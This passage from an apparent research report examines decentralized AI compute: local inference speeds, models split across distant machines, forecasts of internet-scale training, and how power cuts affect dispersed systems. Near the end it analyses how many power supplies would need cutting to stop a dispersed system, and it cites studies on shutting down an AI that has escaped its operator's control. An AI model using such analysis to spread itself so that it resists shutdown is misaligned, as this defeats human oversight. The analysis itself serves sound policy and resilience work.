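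Published scores also tend to come from versions running in data centers with little or no quantization, and a heavily compressed copy at home may do worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index in two years, and calls this a doubling every 10.7 months. But the final model fits on the laptop only if much of it is stored at about 2 bits per weight, and the 47 is probably the full version's score. Doubling also means little on this kind of scale. Artificial Analysis's page on *Qwen3.8 27B* shows that the unchanged model's score fell from 52 to 20 after the index switched to harder tests.

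The gap between local and frontier models may matter little for ordinary questions. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a study that tested more than 20 local models on a million real queries and compared their answers with those of frontier models. The local models successfully answered 88.7 percent of the queries. Each query was a single question with a single answer, so the result does not extend to agents or long conversations.

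### What a small site gives up

A machine with many users can batch their requests, which means processing them together. It reads each weight from memory once and uses it for everyone's next token, so serving 64 users takes far less than 64 times the work of serving one. A home with one user cannot take advantage of this.

On two Sparks at their rated 480 watts, GPT-OSS-120B would use about 12 joules per token for one user. StorageReview measured up to 505 tokens per second in total with 64 requests at once, which works out to about 1 joule per token. Each user received only 8 tokens per second, however. Data centers have enough users to keep their batches full at nearly all hours.

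The mixture-of-experts design makes large models fast for a single user on small hardware, but these models gain less than dense models from serving many requests at once. In StorageReview's tests, going from 1 to 64 simultaneous requests raised the total speed of two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, by a factor of about 50. For two mixture-of-experts models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 Coder 30B, the factor was 14. This is probably because 64 users' tokens go to different experts, so the machine has to read most of the model at every step.

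Long inputs are also slow. At 1,600 tokens per second, eight Sparks process an 8,000-token prompt in 5 seconds. With eight such prompts at once, each user waits about 17 seconds. GLM-5.3 accepts up to a million tokens, which would take more than ten minutes to process even if the speed did not drop. On four Sparks, four users who each sent 16,384 tokens waited about 20 seconds for the first word of a reply.

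Long conversations also compete with the weights for memory. In Exxact's *Benchmarking Local AI Agents on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, the 120-billion-weight Nemotron did best in isolated tests but left too little memory for an agent's instructions and history. A 30-billion-weight version worked better in practice. Newer designs reduce this problem. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that 69 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of separate results for every earlier token, so only the other 24 layers need more memory as the conversation grows.

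Agents combine all of these demands. At its highest reasoning setting, Qwen3.8 27B averages 28.8 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, running in data centers at 64 tokens per second. That implies it writes about 110,000 tokens per task, which would take one Spark around two and a half hours at 12 tokens per second. The model also takes in about 77 tokens for every one it writes. Most of this input is probably earlier parts of the same task, which a machine can avoid reprocessing only if it has enough memory to keep the results.

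A household could therefore run a few capable agents, but not thousands. If eight Sparks can run eight GLM-5.3 agents at about 8 tokens per second each, 1,000 agents would need 125 such clusters. The 1,000 machines would cost about $4 million at the launch price and draw up to 240 kilowatts. They would all depend on the same electricity connection if they were in one building. If each cluster were in a different home, a power cut at one home would stop only eight agents, though a citywide blackout could stop them all if the homes were close together.

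## Measurements of one model split between distant machines

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, more than any home computer has. Several sites could still run it together if each held one pipeline stage, as the nodes did when training Pluralis-8B. But a model has to finish each token of its answer before starting the next, so the delays between sites recur for every token.

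### The speed limit for one conversation

Suppose ten sites each hold a tenth of a model's layers. The first site processes the latest token and sends its results to the second, which does the same for the third. The tenth site chooses the next token and sends it back to the first, which can only then begin another round. Each token therefore takes ten calculations and ten trips between sites:

tokens per second = 1 ÷ (total calculation time + total link delay)

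If each site calculates for 10 milliseconds, the results are:

| Delay per link | Calculation | Links | Time per token | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 100 ms | 20 ms | 120 ms | 8.3 tokens/s |
| 50 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms | 1.7 tokens/s |

Only the first arrangement generates text fast enough to read comfortably. Faster chips would barely help the second, which could not exceed 2 tokens per second even if calculation took no time.

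The formula matches measurements well. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) split Llama 3.1 8B among three Intel PCs on one Wi-Fi network and added artificial delays. Each token crossed a delayed connection four times, twice on the way out and twice on the way back. Without the added delays, a token took 80 milliseconds.

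| Added delay per crossing | Speed from the formula | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 8.3 tokens/s | 8.2 tokens/s |
| 50 ms | 3.6 tokens/s | 3.3 tokens/s |
| 100 ms | 2.1 tokens/s | 2.0 tokens/s |

Bandwidth matters less for a single conversation, except when the prompt is long. In this test, one token's results took up 16 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit home connection can upload in about 2 milliseconds. But the stages process all of a prompt's tokens together, so a 1,000-token prompt would produce 16 megabytes of results at each stage. Sending them over nine such connections in turn would take about 20 seconds, unless the software sent them in overlapping pieces.

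### Serving many conversations at once

In the example with 50-millisecond links, each site works for 10 milliseconds and then waits 590 milliseconds for the same conversation to return. It can serve other users during that wait. Sixty conversations, started 10 milliseconds apart, would keep all ten sites busy and produce a total of 100 tokens per second. Each user would still get only 1.7 tokens per second, because every token still has to pass through all ten sites.

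Sharing usually slows each user down a little. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam ran the 8-billion-weight model on two PCs, one user got 16.3 tokens per second. Two users got 29.3 in total, or 14.7 each.

### Petals

Petals, a volunteer network that appeared in 2022, showed that such a system could work over the internet. It was part of BigScience, the research project that also produced BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. Volunteers' machines, called servers, each held some of a model's layers. A user's computer, called the client, chose a chain of servers that together held all the layers.

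BigScience's project page, *Petals*, advertises up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B, but does not describe the hardware used or the distances between machines. The developers' NeurIPS paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail and reports lower speeds. The developers ran BLOOM on 14 servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, and one user got 0.83 tokens per second.

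A person with one small graphics card could instead keep the model in ordinary memory and load the layers onto the card in turn, but this would be even slower. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that it could produce at most 0.18 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast card.

On a test network, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with twelve. Using smaller machines therefore adds more delay, because the model needs more stages and each stage adds another delay.

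### Speeds measured in 2025 and 2026

Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, tested Petals independently of its developers. They ran BLOOM on real graphics chips with simulated network delays, while new requests kept arriving. Petals averaged roughly 4 to 7 seconds per token, including the wait for a server.

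Most of that wait came from how Petals used the servers' memory rather than from distance. Petals filled the memory with layers and left too little for the KV caches of several conversations, so new requests had to wait for old ones to finish. Sun and colleagues put fewer layers on each server, which cut the average wait to between 1 and 2 seconds. They were promoting their own method, but the result shows that poor use of memory can cause more delay than the network does.

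*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a system that extends Petals. The team tested it with a model of 30 billion weights over real internet connections between single machines in California, New Jersey and Canada. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam ran Llama 3.1 70B on four PCs in Intel's cloud, whose traffic had to pass through a relay server. A round trip between two of the PCs took about 32 milliseconds, though they may have been close together.

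| System | Weights | Machines | Conversations | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | 176 billion | 14 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals, tested by Chen and colleagues | 30 billion | 3 | 32 | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee | 30 billion | 3 | 32 | 108 | 3.4 |
| Intel PCs | 70 billion | 4 | 1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Intel PCs, with drafting | 70 billion | 4 | 1 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
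| Intel PCs, with drafting | 70 billion | 4 | 2 | 6.43 | 3.21 |

BloomBee's advantage came mainly from splitting the 32 conversations into smaller groups. While one group's results were in transit, the chip could work on the next group. Compressing the results added a small further gain.

The "drafting" in the table is speculative decoding, the same idea Nvidia used when its Sparks predicted several tokens ahead. A small model on the first PC guesses the next ten tokens, and the four stages check all ten in one pass and keep the guesses before the first mistake. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam estimate that each pass yielded about 7.5 tokens on average. Speed only tripled, because drafting and checking the guesses also take time. Guessing 15 tokens ahead was slower than guessing ten.

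Drafting works less well for large batches over slow links, because the sites have to send results for every guess in every conversation. With 32 conversations and 250-megabit links, Chen and colleagues found that drafting reduced total output from 95 to 75 tokens per second, even after their software discarded 60 percent of the guesses. Drafting still helped at data center network speeds.

Sending less data between the machines can also increase speed greatly. At each step, the last stage calculates a score for every possible next token, and for Llama 3.1 these scores take up about 500 kilobytes. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam sent only the winning token and its probability, which take up 8 bytes. With two users sharing the 8-billion-weight model through the relay, this raised total speed from 2.8 to 22.9 tokens per second.

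*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system, tested on volunteers' machines, produced on average 1.58 times as much text as earlier decentralized systems, and up to 3.6 times as much. The system splits each copy of the model into as few stages as possible and tries to keep each copy within one region. For each request, it picks the fastest available chain of stages, which can come from different copies.

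Newer projects have made such networks easier to join. Mesh LLM connects participants' computers without a central server, though two relays help machines that cannot reach each other directly. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes how the system works but gives no speeds. SwarmLLM divides a model among the devices in a shared online room. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) announced a public session for September to find out, among other things, whether SwarmLLM was slow.

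### When a stage disappears mid-answer

If a site loses power halfway through an answer, the conversation loses that site's layers and the KV cache they had built up. Another machine with the same layers can replace the weights at once, but it doesn't have the cache. The simplest remedy is to restart the answer, but with many unreliable machines, a long answer might never finish.

Petals avoids this by having the client keep everything it has sent to each stage. When a server disappears, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the stored inputs. The new server uses them to rebuild the missing cache, and the other stages don't have to repeat any work. For a model as wide as GPT-3, the inputs for 1,000 tokens total about 24 megabytes and take 2 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

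Borzunov and colleagues tested how Petals handles failures, using a model with 7 billion weights split into four stages. They made one in every 1,000 messages between stages fail, or about four per 1,024-token answer. Petals' speed fell from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens per second, while the speed of a system that restarted after every failure fell from 15.5 to 0.5. When one message in 100 failed, Petals ran at 2.2 tokens per second, and the restarting system did not finish within an hour. The failed stages came back immediately in this test, so it measured the slowdown from rebuilding a cache but not from finding another machine.

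Recovery is quick only if another running machine already holds the missing layers. If none does, every conversation stops until one loads them, which takes a few minutes in Petals. Petals' servers regularly check which layers are in short supply and switch to those layers if doing so would noticeably raise total output.

The developers simulated this with 206 servers that joined and left in a daily cycle. At the quietest times only 15 to 25 were online, enough to hold each layer once or twice. When servers chose their layers at random, the network usually had no complete copy of the model and produced nothing. With Petals' method, the network always had a complete copy, and its output was usually within 10 to 15 percent of the best possible.

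Berenbaum and Venkatachalam state that their system of Intel PCs has no fault tolerance. In an earlier seven-stage setup, one PC's graphics chip failed while the system was generating an answer. Mesh LLM notifies the other machines when one drops out, but McKelvey does not explain what happens to an answer in progress.

### Which tasks suit split models

A full copy at each site is nearly always faster. Sun and colleagues compare the two arrangements for a model with L layers, where each layer takes time τ to calculate and a round trip between the client and a server takes time t:

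one layer per server: time per token = L × (t + τ)

all layers on one server: time per token = t + L × τ

With 80 layers, a 50-millisecond round trip and 1 millisecond per layer, the chain takes 4.1 seconds per token and the full copy takes 0.13 seconds. The second figure overestimates the time, because a server with the whole model can write a complete answer without contacting the client after each token.

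*Inference economics of language models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for chips inside data centers, where separate copies of a model usually beat a pipeline unless memory is short. Mesh LLM automatically follows the same rule, splitting a model only when no single machine can hold it.

Better hardware is making such cases rarer. The 70-billion-weight model that Berenbaum and Venkatachalam spread over four PCs takes up 36 gigabytes, so one DGX Spark could hold it and generate up to about 7.6 tokens per second without drafting. Splitting mainly makes sense for the very largest models, and none of these studies measured the speed of a model with a trillion weights or more.

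Kimi K3.1 Pro split across 12 Sparks in 12 homes could generate at most about 2.3 tokens per second without drafting, by a rough estimate, and real speeds would be lower. The model uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The Sparks would take about 190 milliseconds to read them one after another, and twelve links of 20 milliseconds each would add 240 milliseconds.

That is too slow for most agents. Qwen3.8 27B typically generates 110,000 tokens per task, which would take more than 13 hours at this rate and more than five and a half hours even at the Intel PCs' 5.42 tokens per second.

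Chen and colleagues recommend split models for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large collections of documents, writing routine reports or captioning photos. At 108 tokens per second, their three machines could generate about 9 million tokens a day. Processing existing text is faster, because all the tokens in a passage can move through the stages together. The 14 Petals servers that generated 0.83 tokens per second could process existing text at 179 tokens per second.

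### What a power cut does to each arrangement

If 12 homes each hold a different stage of the model and there are no spares, a power cut at one home stops the model for everyone. If each home lost power for 10 hours a year, always at different times, the split model would be unavailable for 120 hours a year. If each home held a full copy instead, at least one copy would always have power.

Spare stages help, but less than the amount of spare hardware suggests. Suppose 20 equal sites, all fully busy, run a ten-stage model with two sites for each stage. A power cut at one site removes 5 percent of the computing power but half the capacity of one stage. Every token has to pass through that stage, so total output falls by half until another machine takes over some of that stage's work. If a second site then fails at random, it has a one in 19 chance of holding the only remaining copy of the stage.

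Petals, like SWARM, assigns layers without considering where the spare copies are, so a regional blackout could remove both copies of a stage. Tong and colleagues keep each copy of the model within one region to avoid slow links, which should also help in a blackout. If several regions each hold a complete copy, the others can keep working when one loses power, whereas a single copy split across those regions would fail if any of them lost power.

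The machines also need working connections. All the traffic between the four Intel PCs passed through relay servers near Seattle. If those servers had lost power and no other relay had taken over, the PCs could not have produced any tokens together, even if they had stayed on.

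## Estimates of how much scattered computing power could be gathered

Covenant-72B, the largest public training run over the internet, used roughly 160 data center chips, while developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands. Even with software that worked perfectly over slow connections, anyone building a decentralized network to match them would have to find that many chips and persuade their owners to lend or rent them out. In December 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of how large such networks could become.

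### The forecast and its arithmetic

Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and found that the computation used in the largest runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

If both trends continue, decentralized runs gain on the frontier by a factor of 20 ÷ 5, or 4, every year. The time to catch up is then:

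years = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

If frontier training runs use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralized runs, the formula gives 5.0 years for decentralized training to catch up. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits a gap closer to 2,000. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B (about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP), which gives 5.4 years. Either way, decentralized training would catch up around 2031.

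The result is sensitive to the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase over exactly five years is 14-fold a year instead of 20-fold, and closing a 1,700-fold gap would then take about seven years. The trend also started with very small runs. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest ones in the forecast takes about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under an hour. Growing quickly from there is easy because it doesn't require raising much money.

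Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that decentralized developers will catch up this decade. The companies with the most money have little reason to take part, since they can build data centers that do the same work more efficiently, so small companies would have to gather the hardware. Even if they performed as many computations as frontier developers, they would lose some of the benefit by synchronizing infrequently.

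The forecast is also doubtful because the run at the crossing point would be so large. After 5.4 years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. To finish it in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, a network would need nearly 600 million H100-equivalents, more than 35 times as many as existed when Epoch AI made the forecast. The frontier companies could not get that many chips either unless production grew enormously, so at least one of the two trends would probably have stopped holding by then.

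### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's AI chips

To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI compared decentralized training with two large networks and with the total supply of AI chips. The table adds a 100-day training run on all those chips at 30 percent of their peak speed.

| Comparison | Size | Possible training run | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1/24 |
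| Bitcoin mining equipment, by cost | About $30 billion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 times |
| All AI chips in late 2025 | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 8 × 10^28 FLOP | 160 times |

Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people's computers simulate how proteins move, for drug research. At its peak, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, it was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. At that speed, it would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as was used to train GPT-4 and 44 times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B.

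This comparison assumes that volunteers' peak enthusiasm would last for more than three months, for a project with less obvious appeal than fighting a pandemic. It also assumes that their computers could do a different kind of work. Each Folding@home machine received a small, separate task and could return the result hours later. Machines training a model have to hold at least part of it in memory and keep exchanging updates, which many of the volunteers' computers could not have done. However, hardware has improved a great deal since then. On paper, about 2,500 H100s working at 16 bits per number would match Folding@home's peak.

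The Bitcoin figure is based on the cost of the mining network. Bitcoin miners compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winners in its own currency. One mining company estimated that the capacity to make a quintillion guesses per second costs $30 million in machines and buildings. Epoch AI multiplied that by the network's 943 quintillion guesses per second to get $28 billion, about enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center. Such a data center could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a few months.

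Bitcoin's specialized mining chips could not take part in this because they can only solve the mining puzzle. The comparison therefore assumes that investors would put as much money into new AI chips as they have put into mining. They would need a similar reward, but a network that gives away its finished model has less to sell. Bitcoin's software can also check a miner's answer almost instantly and pay for it automatically, whereas Covenant-72B's validator had to run the model to judge whether an update was any good.

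The mining company's figures suggest that electricity would not be the obstacle. Its machines use 15 joules per trillion guesses, so a network of only these machines would draw about 14 gigawatts. The same money buys only about a fourteenth as many gigawatts of AI chips, because they cost much more per watt.

Data center AI chips are suitable hardware because they have plenty of memory, and many already sit in clusters with fast connections, so each cluster could hold a full replica of the model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice its 16-bit speed. At 30 percent of the 8-bit speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 percent of the world's stock, for 100 days. If the five companies that own 71 percent of the chips took no part, the run would need about one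 in 45 of the rest.

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that a significant fraction of these chips could be idle for long periods. Later evidence makes that less likely. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five largest frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest was also in use, including for social media recommendation systems, smaller AI companies, biology models and robotics. The price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent during the year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one SpaceXAI data center and part of another. An owner with spare chips could therefore rent them out fairly easily, and a decentralized network would have to offer a similar price.

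The marketplace Lium charges $5.05 an hour for a B200. At that price, the roughly 40,000 B200s needed for a run of Grok 4's size would cost nearly $500 million for 100 days, while renting Covenant-72B's nodes would have cost about $1.3 million. Splitting the larger run among many replicas would make training less efficient and raise the bill further, perhaps several times over.

Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large and that their rapid growth could last another 3 to 6 years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The 3-to-6-year range instead matches 4-fold annual growth. Decentralized runs are gaining on the frontier at that rate, and Epoch AI may have used it by mistake. If so, a network that kept to the trend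 would reach the size estimated from Bitcoin before the end of 2028. The frontier, growing fivefold a year, would by then be more than ten times larger than the network.

### What happened in 2026

The 20-fold trend did not hold in 2026, at least among publicly documented runs. Starting from Consilience 40B, it would have led to a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, which still appears to be the largest run, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth as much, and its training was already under way when Epoch AI made the forecast. Pluralis-8B followed in the summer and used about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

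The trend is based on a handful of record-setting runs, so it moves in jumps, and one weak year doesn't prove that the growth has ended. One well-funded project could return it to its earlier path, but that project would need to be 12 times as large as Covenant-72B just to reach the level projected for the end of 2026.

The change in the gap is harder to estimate because frontier developers disclose so little. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The gap is about 1,000-fold when measured against Grok 4. If frontier runs have grown another fivefold since the forecast, the gap is about 5,000-fold, and decentralized training would need more than six years to catch up even if it immediately resumed its 20-fold growth.

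The supply of chips grew much faster than the networks did. Epoch AI raised its estimate for the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, with perhaps 12 to 16 million of them running. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applies to all chips sold, the total will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than the 1.74 million at which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

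These totals are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The totals also include chips that customers have received but not yet installed, and they assume the speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion. A run as large as Grok 4 would now need only about 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips, and no decentralized network has come close to gathering that many.

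A slowdown at the frontier would help decentralized developers. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Frontier training runs can grow faster than that only while the leading companies take a larger share of the capacity. Epoch AI expects this faster growth to end within a few years unless chip production speeds up dramatically. If frontier runs then grew only as fast as the chip supply, a decentralized network growing 20-fold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over three years. The network would still have to find chips while the leading companies were using most of them.

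### How much home computers could add

Gaming cards are not included in these totals, because Epoch AI counts only chips intended for data centers. A rough estimate of what home computers could contribute to training multiplies five quantities:

usable speed = number of cards × peak speed × share of owners who join × share of the day switched on × share of peak speed put to use

Pluralis-8B required graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which rules out most gaming computers and all phones. The RTX 4090 has exactly 24 gigabytes and a peak speed of about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a sixth of an H100's. A well-run data center cluster uses around 40 percent of its chips' peak speed. Pluralis-8B was 63 percent as efficient as such a cluster, so it used about 25 percent of its cards' peak speed. The other quantities in the table are assumptions, chosen to show which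 matter most.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with at least 24 GB | 3 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Owners who join | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Hours per day | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Share of peak speed used | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Training in 100 days | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Relative to Grok 4 | 1/700 | 1/8 | 3 times |

The cautious estimate is slightly more computing power than was used to train Covenant-72B, and the generous one is well above what was used for Grok 4. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of owners would join. The middle estimate would require half a million people, while applications to join Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses. Unless someone compensated them, volunteers would also have to pay for electricity. Running a 450-watt card for eight hours a day over 100 days uses 360 kilowatt-hours,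 which would cost a US household around $60.

The middle case is probably optimistic about the software too. If a computer had to repeat Pluralis-8B's seven-hour probation every time its owner switched it on, a computer that was on for eight hours a day would train for only one, and the total would fall to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Organizers would need a much quicker way to readmit computers that had already passed probation.

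Memory is also a problem. At Pluralis-8B's ratio of about 16 gigabytes per billion weights, a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would need nearly 11,000 gigabytes, or more than 450 cards, for a single copy. A pipeline with hundreds of stages in people's homes, instead of Pluralis-8B's seven, could be far less than 25 percent efficient. No experiment has tested such a pipeline.

### Claims that home devices outweigh AI companies

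Some popular estimates make consumer hardware look much more important. The economist DeLong suggests in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (2026), a blog post about the computers in his house, that most of the world's computing power is now in people's pockets and on their desks. He puts the world total at 10^10 TOPS (trillion operations per second) and tentatively assigns only 4 × 10^8 of it to supercomputers, heavily used cloud servers and corporate systems.

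At 1,979 TOPS per H100, personal devices would equal about 4.9 million H100s. That is almost three times the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so the claim that home devices have more computing power than an AI company can be true in theory.

However, DeLong's figure for data centers is far too low. He assigns 4 × 10^8 TOPS to all intensively used machines, which equals about 200,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of 1,475,000. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, they supplied about 3.2 × 10^10 TOPS, roughly three times his total for every computer in the world. By these numbers, dedicated AI chips supply more than three times as much computing power as consumer devices.

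Total peak speed is also a poor guide to how much computing power anyone could gather. Much of the consumer total comes from phones and laptops with too little memory to train even one stage of a large model, and from chips designed to run small models rather than train them. Five million RTX 4090s, all running day and night, would have a combined peak of about 830,000 H100-equivalents, just over half of Colossus 2. DeLong estimates that the heavily used 4 percent of capacity does about 80 percent of the real work. He is right in his main point that most people's devices sit idle, but idle phones are not necessarily useful for training.

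### Training a new model or running many copies

Running an existing model requires far less computing power than training a new one, and small amounts are useful straight away. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, could generate with Kimi K2.6. This open-weight model has a trillion weights, and Epoch AI described it in May as the most capable open model on its index.

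At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and a rack has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. A theoretical calculation gives about 640,000 tokens per second per rack for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI lowered this estimate to 400,000 after comparing its formulas with 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, so one rack can serve about 11,400 conversations at once.

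Measured by 8-bit speed, a rack equals about 180 H100s. Training a model like Grok 4 in 100 days would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 550 racks. The same racks could instead run 6.3 million simultaneous conversations with Kimi K2.6. A single rack would take 150 years to train the model, but it could serve 11,400 users at once today.

Agents need much more computing per token because they work with longer inputs. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's GB200 and GB300 racks falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. One rack would then produce about 10,000 tokens per second, enough for about 290 agents, and 550 racks could run about 160,000 agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for this kind of work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general, partly because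 an agent's speed depends heavily on memory.

Home computers are also better suited to running models than to training them. Kimi K2.6 would need at least 21 cards with 24 gigabytes each, but Qwen3.8 27B fits on one. In the middle case, about 170,000 of the half-million participating cards would be switched on at any moment if their owners' hours were spread evenly around the clock, and each could run its own copy of Qwen3.8 27B. The same cards would need more than two years to do as much arithmetic as the training of Grok 4, even if the pipeline worked as well as Pluralis-8B's.

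## Analyses of what an electricity cut would leave running

How a power cut affects a dispersed AI system depends on which machines share an electricity supply and what each machine does, neither of which can be reliably inferred from the number of sites.

### The share lost to one cut

To measure how exposed a system is, add up the computing power on each separate electricity supply, take the largest sum, and divide it by the total:

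share lost to one cut = most computing power on any one supply ÷ total computing power

A system with many sites can lose more of its computing power to a single electricity cut than a system with few. Suppose a system has 101 sites, each with its own supply. One site has half the computing power, and the other 100 have half a percent each. Cutting power to the largest site removes 50 percent. In a system of three equal sites on separate supplies, one cut removes about 33 percent.

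The result also depends on what fails, so a single figure means little unless the kind of failure is specified. For example, four equal sites might each have their own connection, with two sharing a substation and all four on one regional grid. The share lost would then be 25 percent if one connection failed, 50 percent if the shared substation failed, and 100 percent in a grid-wide blackout.

The share of computing power lost in a blackout also depends on whose total is counted. Colossus 2 would have about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power if about 50 million H100-equivalents exist by the end of 2026. A blackout there would barely reduce the world's total but could interrupt much of its owner's work.

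### Three hypothetical cases

The table applies the measure to one campus, eight equal data centers, and 400 equal home computers. Two of the data centers share a substation, and all eight are on the same regional grid. The homes are spread across 150 substations in several countries, with at most 20 on any one substation and 160 on any one grid. The figures leave out backup power, though on-site generation can outlast a grid cut.

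| System | Lost to one substation failure | Lost to one grid failure |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 100% | 100% |
| Eight data centers | 25% | 100% |
| 400 homes | 5% | 40% |

Cutting power to a single campus stops both training and inference there, though training can resume later from a checkpoint. Another site with a copy of the weights can keep answering users, but only as many as its chips can handle.

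If each of the eight data centers has a full replica of the model, training can continue at three-quarters speed after the substation shared by two of them fails, provided the syncer, the program that merges their updates, still has power. If each data center instead holds an eighth of the layers, the same failure stops training. Losing the only copy of the syncer, or of another coordinator, would also halt progress, even if every other chip were still running.

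How much inference can continue after two of the eight data centers lose power depends on how busy the sites were before the cut. If each site has a full copy of the model and was using 60 percent of its capacity, the remaining six can take over all the work and will be 80 percent busy. If all eight were 90 percent busy, the work would fill 7.2 sites, so with six left, about one request in six would have to wait or go unanswered.

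Home computers can rarely hold a full replica for training, so suppose the 400 homes train a model split into ten stages, with 40 homes per stage. If the largest grid fails, 160 homes lose power. If those homes are spread evenly across the stages, each stage keeps 24 homes and training continues at 60 percent of its speed. If one stage had 30 of its 40 homes on that grid, only ten remain, and training slows to a quarter of its speed until other homes take over some of that stage's work. If all 40 were on that grid, training stops, although 240 homes still have power. An organizer's own machines can be just as critical, as they were in Pluralis-8B.

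For inference, each home could instead run a complete copy of a smaller model, such as Qwen3.8 27B. The grid failure would then stop 160 copies and leave the other 240 unaffected. If the homes split one very large model among them, the failure would again leave it missing stages.

The share of a system lost to one cut measures its vulnerability to an accident. Somebody trying to stop the system would also need to know how many power supplies to cut. Ending all inference would take one cut at the campus, seven substation cuts for the eight data centers, and 150 cuts for the homes. Training could be much easier to stop, because a single cut might shut down the only coordinator or every copy of one stage.

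Data centers with separate connections can also react to the same fault, as they did in Virginia in July 2026. If their backup power had failed, a fault on one line could have stopped many of them, and a count of sites would not have revealed that risk. Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy should cover how data centers behave during such faults.

### Cutting the power on purpose

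According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a deliberate shutdown depends on people finding the dangerous activity in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and interrupting it without creating a greater hazard. Stopping one component may also leave the wider process running, especially if other people or systems have already acted on its output.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct study of whether the US government could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully. It treats an electricity cut as the last of six steps, because a cut is the least precise and the most costly.

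| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
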